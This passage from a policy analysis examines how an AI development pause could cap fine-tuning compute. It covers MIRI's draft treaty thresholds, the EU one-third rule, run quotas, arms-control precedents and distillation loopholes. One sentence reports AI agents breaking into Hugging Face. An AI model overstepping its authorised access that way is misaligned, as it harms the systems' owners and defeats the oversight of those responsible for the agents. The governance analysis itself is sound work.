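Larsen and colleagues think a pause can be worthwhile even if it creates an overhang. The pause does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and a government could lift the limits gradually, or never. They also note that almost every way of slowing down creates some overhang. If companies must move chips from research to serving customers, they can move them back. If they must wait before using a new model, finished models accumulate. To reduce the overhang here, they prefer restricting research on pretraining methods as well as the runs themselves, which would mean inspecting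 experiments that are much smaller and easier to hide.

If a pause exempts fine-tuning, companies can use new post-training methods as soon as they find them. Less unused progress then builds up for them to apply when the pause ends, and the public sees more of what the methods can do. Larsen and colleagues therefore expect a little less overhang from Pachocki's proposal than from a cap on all capabilities. However, the models also become more capable during the pause, which it was meant to prevent.

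The exemption would also affect capability after the pause, because developers would have spent two years learning to get more out of old base models. If Shen and colleagues' result holds for large models, RL improves a model more when its pretraining is better. What developers learned during the pause would then also help them improve the first new base model, probably by more than it helped with the old ones.

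## Limits on the compute of a single fine-tuning run

A per-run cap limits the total FLOP of one training run. Developers can estimate that total before they start, so they know in advance whether a planned run is legal. They couldn't know this under a limit on what a model can do, because nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The most detailed proposal for a per-run cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would stop the development of AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades.

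### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The draft has three compute thresholds. The last two columns of the table are this reference's own calculations. They assume a model with 37 billion active parameters (the same number as the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3) and H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Training compute | Rule above this level | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
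| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report the run and get approval | 45 billion | 7,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 450 billion | 70,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 4.5 trillion | 700,000 |

Post-training has its own limit because of the models that already exist. According to Scher and colleagues, as of mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. An agreement can stop people from making large changes to those models, though not from running them. If only the general limit applied, a developer could take DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and add a third more training in a single run.

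The draft treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a developer who trains a finished model on another trillion tokens of web text can't escape the limit by calling it fine-tuning. For the 37-billion-parameter model, that training would take 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the limit. However, the limit applies to each run separately, so it doesn't by itself stop a developer from doing several permitted runs in a row.

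### Reporting and approval

Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to show the coalition's technical body all of the training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff would read the data under supervision, with a log of what they opened and protections against copying. The staff could refuse the run if the developer did not give them enough access. Since developers often adjust a run partway through, the body would also approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would report each one it made.

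The next step is approval, which two proposals handle differently. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, American and Chinese inspectors are present at the data centre, and the run can't start until they approve it in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or ask for changes. *Article IV*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the decision to an international agency. If the agency hasn't replied after 30 days, the developer may go ahead. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, though governments can appeal against excessive delays.

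The 30-day rule protects developers if the agency never answers, but not if it keeps asking for more time. Joint inspection is harder to cheat, but it lets each government block every medium-sized run in the other country, and a trade dispute would be enough reason to do so. The agency in If Anyone Builds It would keep what it learned about a declared run to itself unless it found a violation, whereas in the version with inspectors, the technical body would share information about declared runs with both governments. A company's training code and RL environments are among its most valuable secrets, so I expect companies to fight this part of the draft very hard.

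Once a run is under way, the authorities can monitor it and ask for checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), including the final model. If they see worrisome capabilities or behavior, they can halt that run or a whole class of runs until they think it is safe to continue. The draft doesn't define "worrisome", which leaves a lot to officials' judgement. Still, the checkpoints would let them test the model itself rather than rely only on a FLOP count.

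The technical body could also exempt runs above 10^24 FLOP, under supervision, for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It could presume approval for smaller runs with these purposes. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto an exemption, while the book's version requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council. The exemption procedure doesn't mention the post-training limit, but the power to allow runs above 10^24 FLOP would presumably extend to fine-tuning runs above that limit.

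### Why the numbers are so low

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* mainly argues that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous AI. Researchers can predict a large model's pretraining loss from smaller experiments, but they can't reliably tell from the loss what the model will be able to do. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and they haven't. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

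MIRI also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. Methods would improve in that time, so 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than in 2025. The lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, need about a week to perform that many operations at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A hobbyist would not use that much compute by accident, and models trained with it have so far seemed harmless.

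Existing laws set much higher thresholds. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26, including fine-tuning. A government that regards 10^25 as the start of serious risk will be reluctant to ban training at a hundredth of that. This is a political problem but a weak argument about safety, since those laws decide which companies have to file documents and assess risks. The threshold for a warning can reasonably be higher or lower than the threshold for a ban, depending on how much harm a mistake would do.

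A better objection is that the ban would prevent some useful work. MIRI accepts that a threshold that is too low would forgo a huge amount of value. People could keep using existing models, so the loss would be in future improvements, including some in safety. The alignment repairs described earlier could still go ahead. By this reference's own upper estimate, one pass over the 2,400 examples that Claude Sonnet 5 prepared for Opus 4.8 would have taken 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming 10,000 tokens per example and a trillion active parameters. That is about one-seventieth of the level at which a developer would have to report the run. But research into faults that show up only in long runs would depend on the exemptions.

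The thresholds may also be too high. MIRI chose them believing that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following summer. If a model is already dangerous to run, limiting its further training does not make it safe, and Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement would then have to control inference too.

### What 10^23 FLOP buys

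The calculation behind the table is short. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the number of tokens allowed is

D = 10^23 / (6 × 3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 4.5 × 10^11

or 450 billion. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and at that speed 10^23 FLOP takes 70,000 chip-hours. A thousand H100s would finish in three days. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars, so this one would cost about $100,000, which many universities could afford.

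For supervised fine-tuning, 450 billion tokens is enormous. A hospital or bank adapting a model would normally stay far below even the reporting threshold of 45 billion. RL uses much more compute, so the cap mainly affects RL.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known public example. It was one of the first open-weight reasoning models and roughly matched OpenAI's o1. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Of these, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental model that helped produce training data for R1, and 41,000 went to R1 itself. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, this reference calculates that R1-Zero took 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and R1 took 6 × 10^22. The true figures may be lower, because chips usually leave much of their arithmetic capacity idle when they generate text one token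 at a time.

So R1-Zero would probably have broken the cap, and R1 would have fitted under it. This suggests that a limit of 10^23 FLOP would not prevent a developer from turning a good pretrained model into a reasoning model, which produced the largest gain in the previous section. Estimates of R1's compute vary, though. MIRI's papers give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for R1, and the difference of 10^24 is several times what the chip-hours imply. Both figures are rounded, so the difference is very uncertain, but a treaty inspector would need to know which estimate of R1's fine-tuning compute was right.

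Some research runs are larger. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* included a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours, which would exceed the cap even if each chip were only as fast as an H100. Leading companies don't publish the compute of their RL runs, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP in total. As a rough illustration, if a tenth of 10^26 FLOP went into RL, that would be 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the cap.

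A capped run adds less capability the more RL the model has already had. If b in the simple formula from the previous section is about 5 points on the capability index, the rough figure from o1 and o3, a model that has already had 10^25 FLOP of RL would gain only 0.02 points from another 10^23, because its total would rise by 1 per cent. A model that has had only 10^22 would end up with eleven times as much RL and gain about 5 points. These figures are this reference's own and apply only to more of the same training. With a new method, or a kind of task the model has never practised, 10^23 FLOP could add a great deal of capability, because the gains would follow a new curve.

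The cap would therefore be quite effective at stopping companies from scaling up their existing RL on their best models, but much less effective at stopping anyone from applying known RL methods to older base models, or new methods to any model.

### What counts towards the cap

The calculations above assume that the cap counts only the computation that updates the weights. If generating the rollouts also counts, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the developer trains once on every rollout, each token takes 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. The cap then allows about 340 billion tokens instead of 450 billion.

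Most developers don't train on everything they generate. They may drop problems that the model always or never solves, or keep only the best attempts. If a fraction f of the generated tokens goes into training, each token that the model trains on takes 6 + 2/f FLOP per parameter, including generation. The table gives this reference's own results for the same 37-billion-parameter model.

| Share of rollout tokens used for training | Training tokens allowed if all rollouts count | Actual compute if only updates count |
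|---|---|---|
| All | 340 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| One in 4 | 190 billion | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| One in 10 | 100 billion | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| One in 100 | 13 billion | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

If the cap counts only the compute used for updates, a developer that trains on one in every hundred tokens it generates can use 34 times as much compute as the cap appears to allow. Selecting this heavily is useful on very hard problems, where a model may succeed only once in a hundred attempts and the successful attempt is the one worth learning from.

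MIRI's draft doesn't explicitly say whether rollouts count toward a run's compute. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including RL and self-play, which suggests that they do. But a developer could generate millions of rollouts in January, save them, and train on a selection in March. It is unclear whether the January inference would count as part of the March run. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has ambiguities and needs more work.

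The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which were written for a purpose other than a pause, count training compute in two ways. For ordinary general-purpose models, developers count only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. For models that may pose systemic risk, they must count cumulative compute, including the computation that generated any synthetic training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The guidelines don't mention RL rollouts by name, but a rollout is text that a model generates for training, so this second rule probably covers them.

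A pause could adopt the cumulative rule, but some of its exceptions would become loopholes. Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible, because nobody can easily tell it apart from other public data. A developer under a cap could generate a huge set of rollouts, publish them and then train on them without that compute counting toward the cap. The European Commission also leaves out failed experiments, research that only teaches people better techniques, and the training of a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from. These exceptions are reasonable for measuring how much compute went into one model, but a pause is also meant to limit what companies learn from their other computing.

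The cap also needs a rule for discarded training. If the three days of RL that Anthropic discarded in February 2026 had counted towards a cap, the company would have had less compute left for the repaired run, which would have given it some reason to tolerate the model's bad habits. If discarded training doesn't count, a developer can try many versions of a run and keep the best. I would count it and let inspectors grant extra compute when a developer discards training for safety reasons.

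Number formats are easier to deal with. Newer chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half. MIRI's draft prevents this discount by counting whichever is higher, the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent. The Commission counts every operation equally.

Small measurement errors matter little. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, and by the logarithmic formula, 30 per cent more RL compute adds only about a tenth as much as a tenfold increase would. Negotiators should spend their time on deciding what to count, because that choice can change the real limit by a factor of 34.

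### The European one-third rule

The EU already uses compute to decide when to regulate fine-tuning. Under its AI Act, companies that put general-purpose models on the market must document them and have a copyright policy, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks. Under the guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

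If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when that model is in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

Crossing the threshold creates duties but no prohibitions. For most models, the modifier only has to document its own changes and the new training data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

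That isn't surprising, given how high the threshold is. For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original compute is 10^24 FLOP, ten times MIRI's post-training cap. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is more than 300 times the cap. The EU's threshold is lower than MIRI's cap only for models trained with less than 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which are very small by today's standards. Davidson and colleagues' survey showed that a modification can change a model's abilities a lot while using far less than a third of the original compute.

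The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion new tokens takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters, so a fixed limit would treat two companies making the same change differently. A relative threshold is fair to companies, but it would be a poor design for a pause. The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues suggest that better pretrained models gain more from a given amount of RL, and a relative cap would allow those models the most fine-tuning. Under MIRI's fixed cap, a model with 400 billion active parameters may train on about 42 billion tokens, compared with 450 billion for the smaller model.

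The one-third rule also doesn't cover the companies a pause would mostly target. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that the rule applies only to companies that modify another developer's model. If the original developer trains its model further, however heavily, the result is legally still the same model. OpenAI could multiply the RL compute of one of its models by ten without triggering the rule, though it would keep its existing duties as the provider.

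The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how the EU amended the Act in May 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards. The guidelines still date from July 2025, and the one-third rule appears unchanged.

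Enforcement has begun, however. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A pause would need a different threshold, but it could use an office like this one, which has legal powers and can ask companies about their training.

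### How a fixed cap loosens

Even a perfectly enforced cap allows more capability each year, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, 10^23 FLOP would achieve after two years what takes 9 × 10^23 today, and after five years what takes 2.4 × 10^25 today. MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster trend. The estimate comes from pretraining. RL methods for language models are newer, so they may well be improving faster.

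A regulator could keep lowering the cap to compensate. If training efficiency triples each year, then by this reference's calculation, holding capability constant would require a cap of 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP after two years, almost down to MIRI's current reporting threshold. After five years the cap would be 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in a day and a half, and nobody could realistically police runs that small. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

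This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. As part of that restriction, any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only AI methods on a whitelist, and inspectors would read the code to check. Methods that developers knew before the agreement would generally be acceptable, but a new one would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. In the previous section's formula, the cap fixes C (compute), and the whitelist is meant to fix m (the efficiency of the method).

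The whitelist would probably work well against a change as visible as a new architecture. It would be harder to apply to the many small improvements that make up most progress, such as a better mix of problems, a better grader or a different way of choosing which rollouts to keep. The draft's definition of AI methods includes how developers select and generate data, so inspectors could object to these too. But they would have to decide whether each new set of RL problems was a new method or just more data, and I doubt two inspectors would often agree.

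Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't have to follow the whitelist, and this exemption matters more now than when MIRI wrote the draft. MIRI calls it a gamble that secret research combined with 10^22 FLOP will not be enough to produce superintelligence. A research ban seemed workable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Chen and colleagues' AI agents have since beaten experienced researchers at finding training methods, in runs that used less than one ten-thousandth of the compute at the reporting threshold. Governments can't interview such agents, and a developer could run thousands of them.

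The draft's other response is to make the thresholds adjustable. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. The procedure is quick enough for an emergency, but steady progress would require lowering the cap every year, and either government could block that by withholding its approval.

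The EU's experience suggests that updates will be slow even without such vetoes. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) criticizes the AI Act's compute threshold because it dates from 2023 and tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and governments had asked for an update, but by April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to one. The EU's problem is partly the reverse of MIRI's. Growing compute brings more and more models under the EU's rules, while better methods let more capable models stay under a cap like MIRI's.

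A treaty could avoid some of this by having the cap fall automatically, say by a factor of three each year, unless both governments agreed to keep it where it was. This is the reference's own suggestion and isn't in MIRI's draft. A government that wanted a looser cap would have to persuade the other one instead of waiting. The schedule might be too slow or too fast, and after several years the cap would still fall so low that runs above it would be too small to detect. Governments would have more time, but they would still need to limit research.

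## Limits on the number of runs in a given period

A per-run cap doesn't limit how often a developer may train. Under a cap of 10^23 FLOP, the post-training limit in MIRI's draft, a developer can finish one permitted run, start another from the resulting weights, and repeat this until the runs add up to many times the cap. A run quota slows this down by limiting the number of runs allowed in a set period. It also slows trial and error, because a developer with four runs can't try fifty training recipes at full size and keep the best.

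No published proposal seems to limit the number of runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set thresholds for total training compute, post-training compute or processing speed, but not for the number of runs. The restraint plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise relies on a compute threshold, chip monitoring and restrictions on research. The example below is therefore original to this report, as are the calculations in this section that have no cited source.

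### Four runs every 90 days

Suppose a pause allows each developer four fine-tuning runs of 10^23 FLOP every 90 days. If a developer uses every run on the same weights, the tenth run, in the third quarter, will bring the total fine-tuning compute to 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft bans any single run. The quota doesn't prevent this, but it makes the ten runs take at least six months. Without a quota, a company with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about seven hours for each run and three days for all ten.

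Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so the quota allows an average of

4 × 10^23 / (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s

which is what about 130 H100s deliver at 40 per cent of peak. The company could still use all 10,000 chips, finish its four runs in 28 hours, and wait out the rest of the quarter.

The next table shows the quota's estimated effect on capability. The estimates use the logarithmic formula for RL, at roughly 5 index points per tenfold increase in compute, and assume that every run is applied to the same model.

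| Further training | Gain if the model has had 10^23 FLOP of RL | Gain if it has had 10^25 FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.5 points | 0.02 points |
| A year under the quota (16 runs) | 6.2 points | 0.3 points |
| A year without it (1,260 runs on 10,000 H100s) | 15.5 points | 5.7 points |

The two figures in the last row are very rough, because they apply the formula far beyond the range where anyone has tested it. Still, the table suggests that a per-run cap without a quota would do little to hold back a company with many chips. With the quota, a frontier developer would gain almost nothing from more of the same RL.

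A chain also stops being worthwhile eventually, because its early runs use old methods. Suppose better chips, better methods and bigger budgets together increase what a developer can achieve per day at a rate g. A run that starts at time t and must end at time D then achieves an amount proportional to e^(gt) × (D − t). This is greatest when D − t = 1/g, so a developer planning to train for longer than 1/g would do better to start later. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a paper about secret training, uses a bound of this kind, which is about four and a half months at the growth rates of an unregulated industry. Under regulation, the paper assumes yearly growth of 6 per cent in hardware, 50 per cent in software and 3 per cent in investment, which gives 740 days. The quota would allow about 33 runs in that time, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek originally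 used to train V3.

### How much trial and error a quota prevents

The results of large training runs depend partly on luck. If the results of similar runs follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation better than the typical run. The best of 300, which is about how many runs the 10,000 chips could complete in a quarter, is about 2.9 standard deviations better. Developers also learn from each failure, which probably matters more than luck. With four runs a quarter, they would have far fewer full-scale runs to learn from.

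Most experiments are much smaller, though. If the quota counted every run regardless of size, the about 150 small attempts that Chen and colleagues' agents made at each alignment problem would take more than nine years. A workable quota therefore has to exempt runs below some size, such as the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval.

With that floor, a developer can test a hundred recipes at 10^21 FLOP each and use its four large runs for the best ones. The quota then mainly slows the discovery of things that appear only in large runs. These include new abilities and the faults in long runs that Chen and colleagues expect small experiments to miss, so the quota slows some safety research too.

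The floor also makes chaining possible again. About a hundred runs just under 10^22 FLOP, each starting where the last one stopped, add up to 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who ignores small runs would not notice the chain.

### What counts as one run

Even above the floor, inspectors and developers will disagree about where one run ends and the next begins. Long runs on thousands of chips often crash, and the developer restarts from the last checkpoint. Nobody would want to count that restart as a second run. But a developer could also stop a run on purpose, look at the results, change the data and the reward, and call the new run a restart.

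Runs are harder to count when they branch from a shared model. Suppose a developer trains a model to 90 per cent of the cap, makes eight copies, and trains each on different data until it reaches the cap of 10^23 FLOP. The total compute is only 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.7 times the cap, because the copies share the first 90 per cent of their training. Depending on the rule, this counts as one run, eight runs or 1.7 runs.

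A hyperparameter sweep raises a similar problem. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Trying five learning rates with each of four batch sizes takes 20 runs. A developer can submit them as a single job, and if each uses 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the whole sweep fits under the cap for one run. In continuous training, a company might update a model every night on that day's conversations. Depending on how a run is defined, this is either 90 runs a quarter or a single run that never ends.

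A simple count of runs makes little sense for small adapters. A provider that trains a LoRA adapter for each of 1,000 business customers carries out 1,000 runs. If each adapter is trained on ten million tokens and the model has 37 billion active parameters, the 1,000 runs together take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. One permitted run uses as much compute as training 68,000 such adapters. Customers also fine-tune open-weight models themselves. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024.

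Merging combines many runs into one model. A developer can train four copies of a model in parallel on different subjects and then average their weights, or, if each run trained an adapter, add all four adapters to the original model. The merging step takes almost no compute. The merged model may lose some of what each copy learned, but it can benefit from all four runs. A rule against consecutive runs on the same weights would not cover this, because the runs happen in parallel on separate copies.

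Data centres already use the job as a unit. AWS's *Quotas*, a page for customers of Amazon's cloud service, lists a default limit of one multi-turn RL fine-tuning job at a time (in multi-turn RL, the model takes several steps in each task), though customers can ask for more. Jobs are easy to count because the scheduling software records them, but a developer decides what goes into each one. A regulator could instead count new sets of deployed weights, or drop the count and give each model lineage (a model and everything trained from it) a FLOP budget.

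| Unit | Easiest way around it | Ordinary work it would hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Put many runs in one job | Restarts after crashes |
| New deployed weights | Train many versions and deploy only the best | Frequent small repairs |
| FLOP budget per lineage | Train another lineage on this model's outputs | Fine-tuning by customers who share a base model |

Deployed weights are the worst unit for a pause, because a company could train as much as it liked for internal use, and the models that do AI research inside companies are among the most important to restrain. The FLOP budget is the best of the three units, because developers gain nothing by splitting a run into pieces. It still needs an additional rule to close one loophole, which is training on another model's outputs.

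### Counting tests in arms control

American officials faced the same problem of definition in 1977. Carter (1977), in *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, told reporters that the United States had proposed limiting test firings of both intercontinental and medium-range missiles to six a year. The written proposal, in the Soviet record *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), was slightly different and would have allowed six flight tests a year of existing land-based intercontinental missiles and six of submarine-launched ones. It would also have banned new intercontinental missiles and changes to existing ones, so the test limit would have supported a ban on improvement, much as a run quota would during a pause.

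The Americans had not yet decided what to count. Twelve days after the Moscow talks, the White House's *SALT and Other Arms Control Issues Addressed in Moscow* (1977) called for an analysis of how many flight tests would be appropriate, including "the definition of what is a test". The Soviets didn't accept the proposal, and in May, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, their foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the proposals brought to Moscow one-sided. He was objecting to the whole package, so his reaction is weak evidence of whether a test quota alone could have succeeded. Missile tests are easier to count than training runs because a launch, unlike a run inside a data centre, is visible from space.

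The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), an earlier agreement covering explosions for engineering projects, dealt with splitting and grouping more carefully. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to set off any individual explosion above 150 kilotons or any group totalling more than 1,500 kilotons. Explosions belonged to a group if each followed the last within five seconds and their sites could be connected by straight lines of no more than 40 kilometres each. A group could exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side could identify each explosion and determine its yield.

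*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a White House explanation, gives the reason American observers gained the right to lower instruments into the hole beside each Soviet device when the planned total yield of a group of explosions was above 150 kilotons. Distant seismic instruments would register only the group's total yield, so one oversized explosion could go unnoticed among smaller ones.

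A pause could borrow this structure by setting one limit for each run and a larger one for a group, and allowing the larger total only where inspectors can measure every part. The treaty's group limit was ten times its individual limit, which is also the ratio between 10^24 and 10^23 in MIRI's draft. Its definition of a group can be applied mechanically, because it relies on seconds and kilometres and nobody has to judge intentions. For training, two runs could belong to the same group if the second starts from weights that the first produced or trains on the resulting model's outputs. The time between them shouldn't matter, because a model retains what it learned in one run however long it is before the next.

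The 1976 treaty didn't limit how many explosions a country could conduct. Its companion, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, required each side to limit its weapon tests "to a minimum", but set no number that the other side could check. A later protocol to the 1976 treaty is a more useful model. By 1 July each year, each side had to say how many explosions above 35 kilotons it planned for the following year, and give details of each one at least 180 days before placing the explosives. AI developers could likewise forecast their large training runs, although 180 days' notice would be far too long.

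### Adding up the compute in a model's history

Once a rule groups runs by their weights, it can add up their compute and stop worrying about where each run begins. The cumulative compute of a model is

C_total(model) = C_total(parent) + C(run)

where the parent is the model whose weights the run started from. A merged model has several parents, and its total includes each run in their histories once. Restarts, nightly updates and runs just below the floor all add to the same total, provided that developers register every new set of weights.

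A limit on cumulative training compute should count only the compute added to each model after the pause began. If the total included pretraining, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would rule out any further fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with three times that much. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes pretraining but sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would allow a model trained with 10^26 FLOP another 9,000 runs of 10^23 FLOP each. Neither limit would control fine-tuning sensibly. Counting from the start of the pause would also spare developers from reconstructing the history of old models, whose training compute is often unknown to outsiders.

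The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already adds up compute across successive runs. The total for a frontier model includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it becomes a frontier model once later training adds more than 10^25 FLOP, however many runs that takes. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that California's vetoed bill SB 1047 apparently wouldn't have counted fine-tuning unless the starting model was already above 10^26 FLOP.

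The rules for a pause could copy most of this sentence, but they would need more detail. The law doesn't define a "material" modification or specify whether generating rollouts counts. It also doesn't mention teacher models, whose outputs are used to train other models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute, so a company that makes a small change to somebody else's large model seems to fall outside the definition. That is reasonable for a law about safety documents, but under a pause ten companies could each add a little training to the same open-weight model and pass it on. The rules would therefore have to count all the compute used to train a model, no matter which companies used it.

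Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning until it exceeds 15 per cent of the model's original training compute "in one instance or in the aggregate". Their aim is to separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining without tracking tens of thousands of small projects. They reach 15 per cent by asking how much extra pretraining makes a measurable difference. They estimate the random variation in loss at about 1 per cent, so a fall of 2 per cent is probably real. Under the scaling law they use, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, which gives

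0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent more compute.

A pause does need to count fine-tuning "in the aggregate", but 15 per cent is much too high a threshold. For DeepSeek-V3 it would be 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Turning V3 into R1 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP by the earlier estimate, or 7 per cent of V3's training compute, so one of the best-known capability gains from RL would not have counted. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a developer under the example quota could chain runs for more than nine years before reaching 15 per cent. The calculation treats fine-tuning as additional pretraining, which is a poor guide to what RL adds.

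### Compute that arrives through other models

A developer with no budget left for one lineage can train another on the first one's outputs, which is called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about ten. In one of their examples, an RL agent that learned from specialist teacher models needed 9.6 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and it eventually did 42 per cent better.

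Two remedies have been suggested for distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The rules could cover a student whenever its teacher was above the threshold, or the threshold for students could be ten times lower. The second is easier to apply. If the limit were 10^23 FLOP, a developer that trained on another model's outputs could use only 10^22. But a fixed reduction would be too strict for some developers and too lenient for others, because the compute saved by distillation varies widely. The best distilled models in one comparison saved 60 per cent of the compute, a factor of 2.5, while another developer reported a factor of 50. The evidence is also limited, since most of the examples are small models from before 2025.

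*Keep the Future Human* instead adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total. It also counts the compute used to prepare fine-tuning data, which would include rollouts. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP teaches one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the student's total becomes 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. This total correctly indicates to an inspector that the student may be more capable than its own training suggests. Under a pause that counts only new training, however, an old and very capable teacher would add nothing to the student's total unless the teacher's pretraining were also counted.

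The widest version of the rule would count all the computation in a model's causal history, including that of the teacher, any model that generated the teacher's data, and so on back to a fixed date. Text shown to predate that date would be exempt. In principle, this closes nearly every loophole, but nobody could apply it to text from the web, which now contains a huge amount of unlabelled AI writing. A student trained on even one page by a frontier model would also have that model's entire total added to its own.

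A narrower rule could work. Developers would have to name every model whose outputs they deliberately generated, bought or collected for a run, and a teacher's compute would count if its outputs made up more than, say, 1 per cent of the training tokens. Inspectors who can read the training data, as in MIRI's draft, could check for obvious omissions. They would probably not catch a developer that paraphrased a teacher's outputs and claimed that people had written them. The 1 per cent threshold is a guess, and a few thousand excellent examples might teach a model a lot while staying below it.

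In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version, which learns faster because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of 20 to 76 per cent compared with training from scratch. At 76 per cent, 10^24 FLOP achieves as much as 4.2 × 10^24 would otherwise. A developer might argue that a model with mostly new parameters is a new model and should fall under the higher limit for ordinary training. Under cumulative accounting, however, it belongs to the existing model's lineage if any of its starting weights came from that model. Pistillo and Villalobos would also lower the threshold to allow for the saving, but the range they give is too wide for a single correction to be fair.

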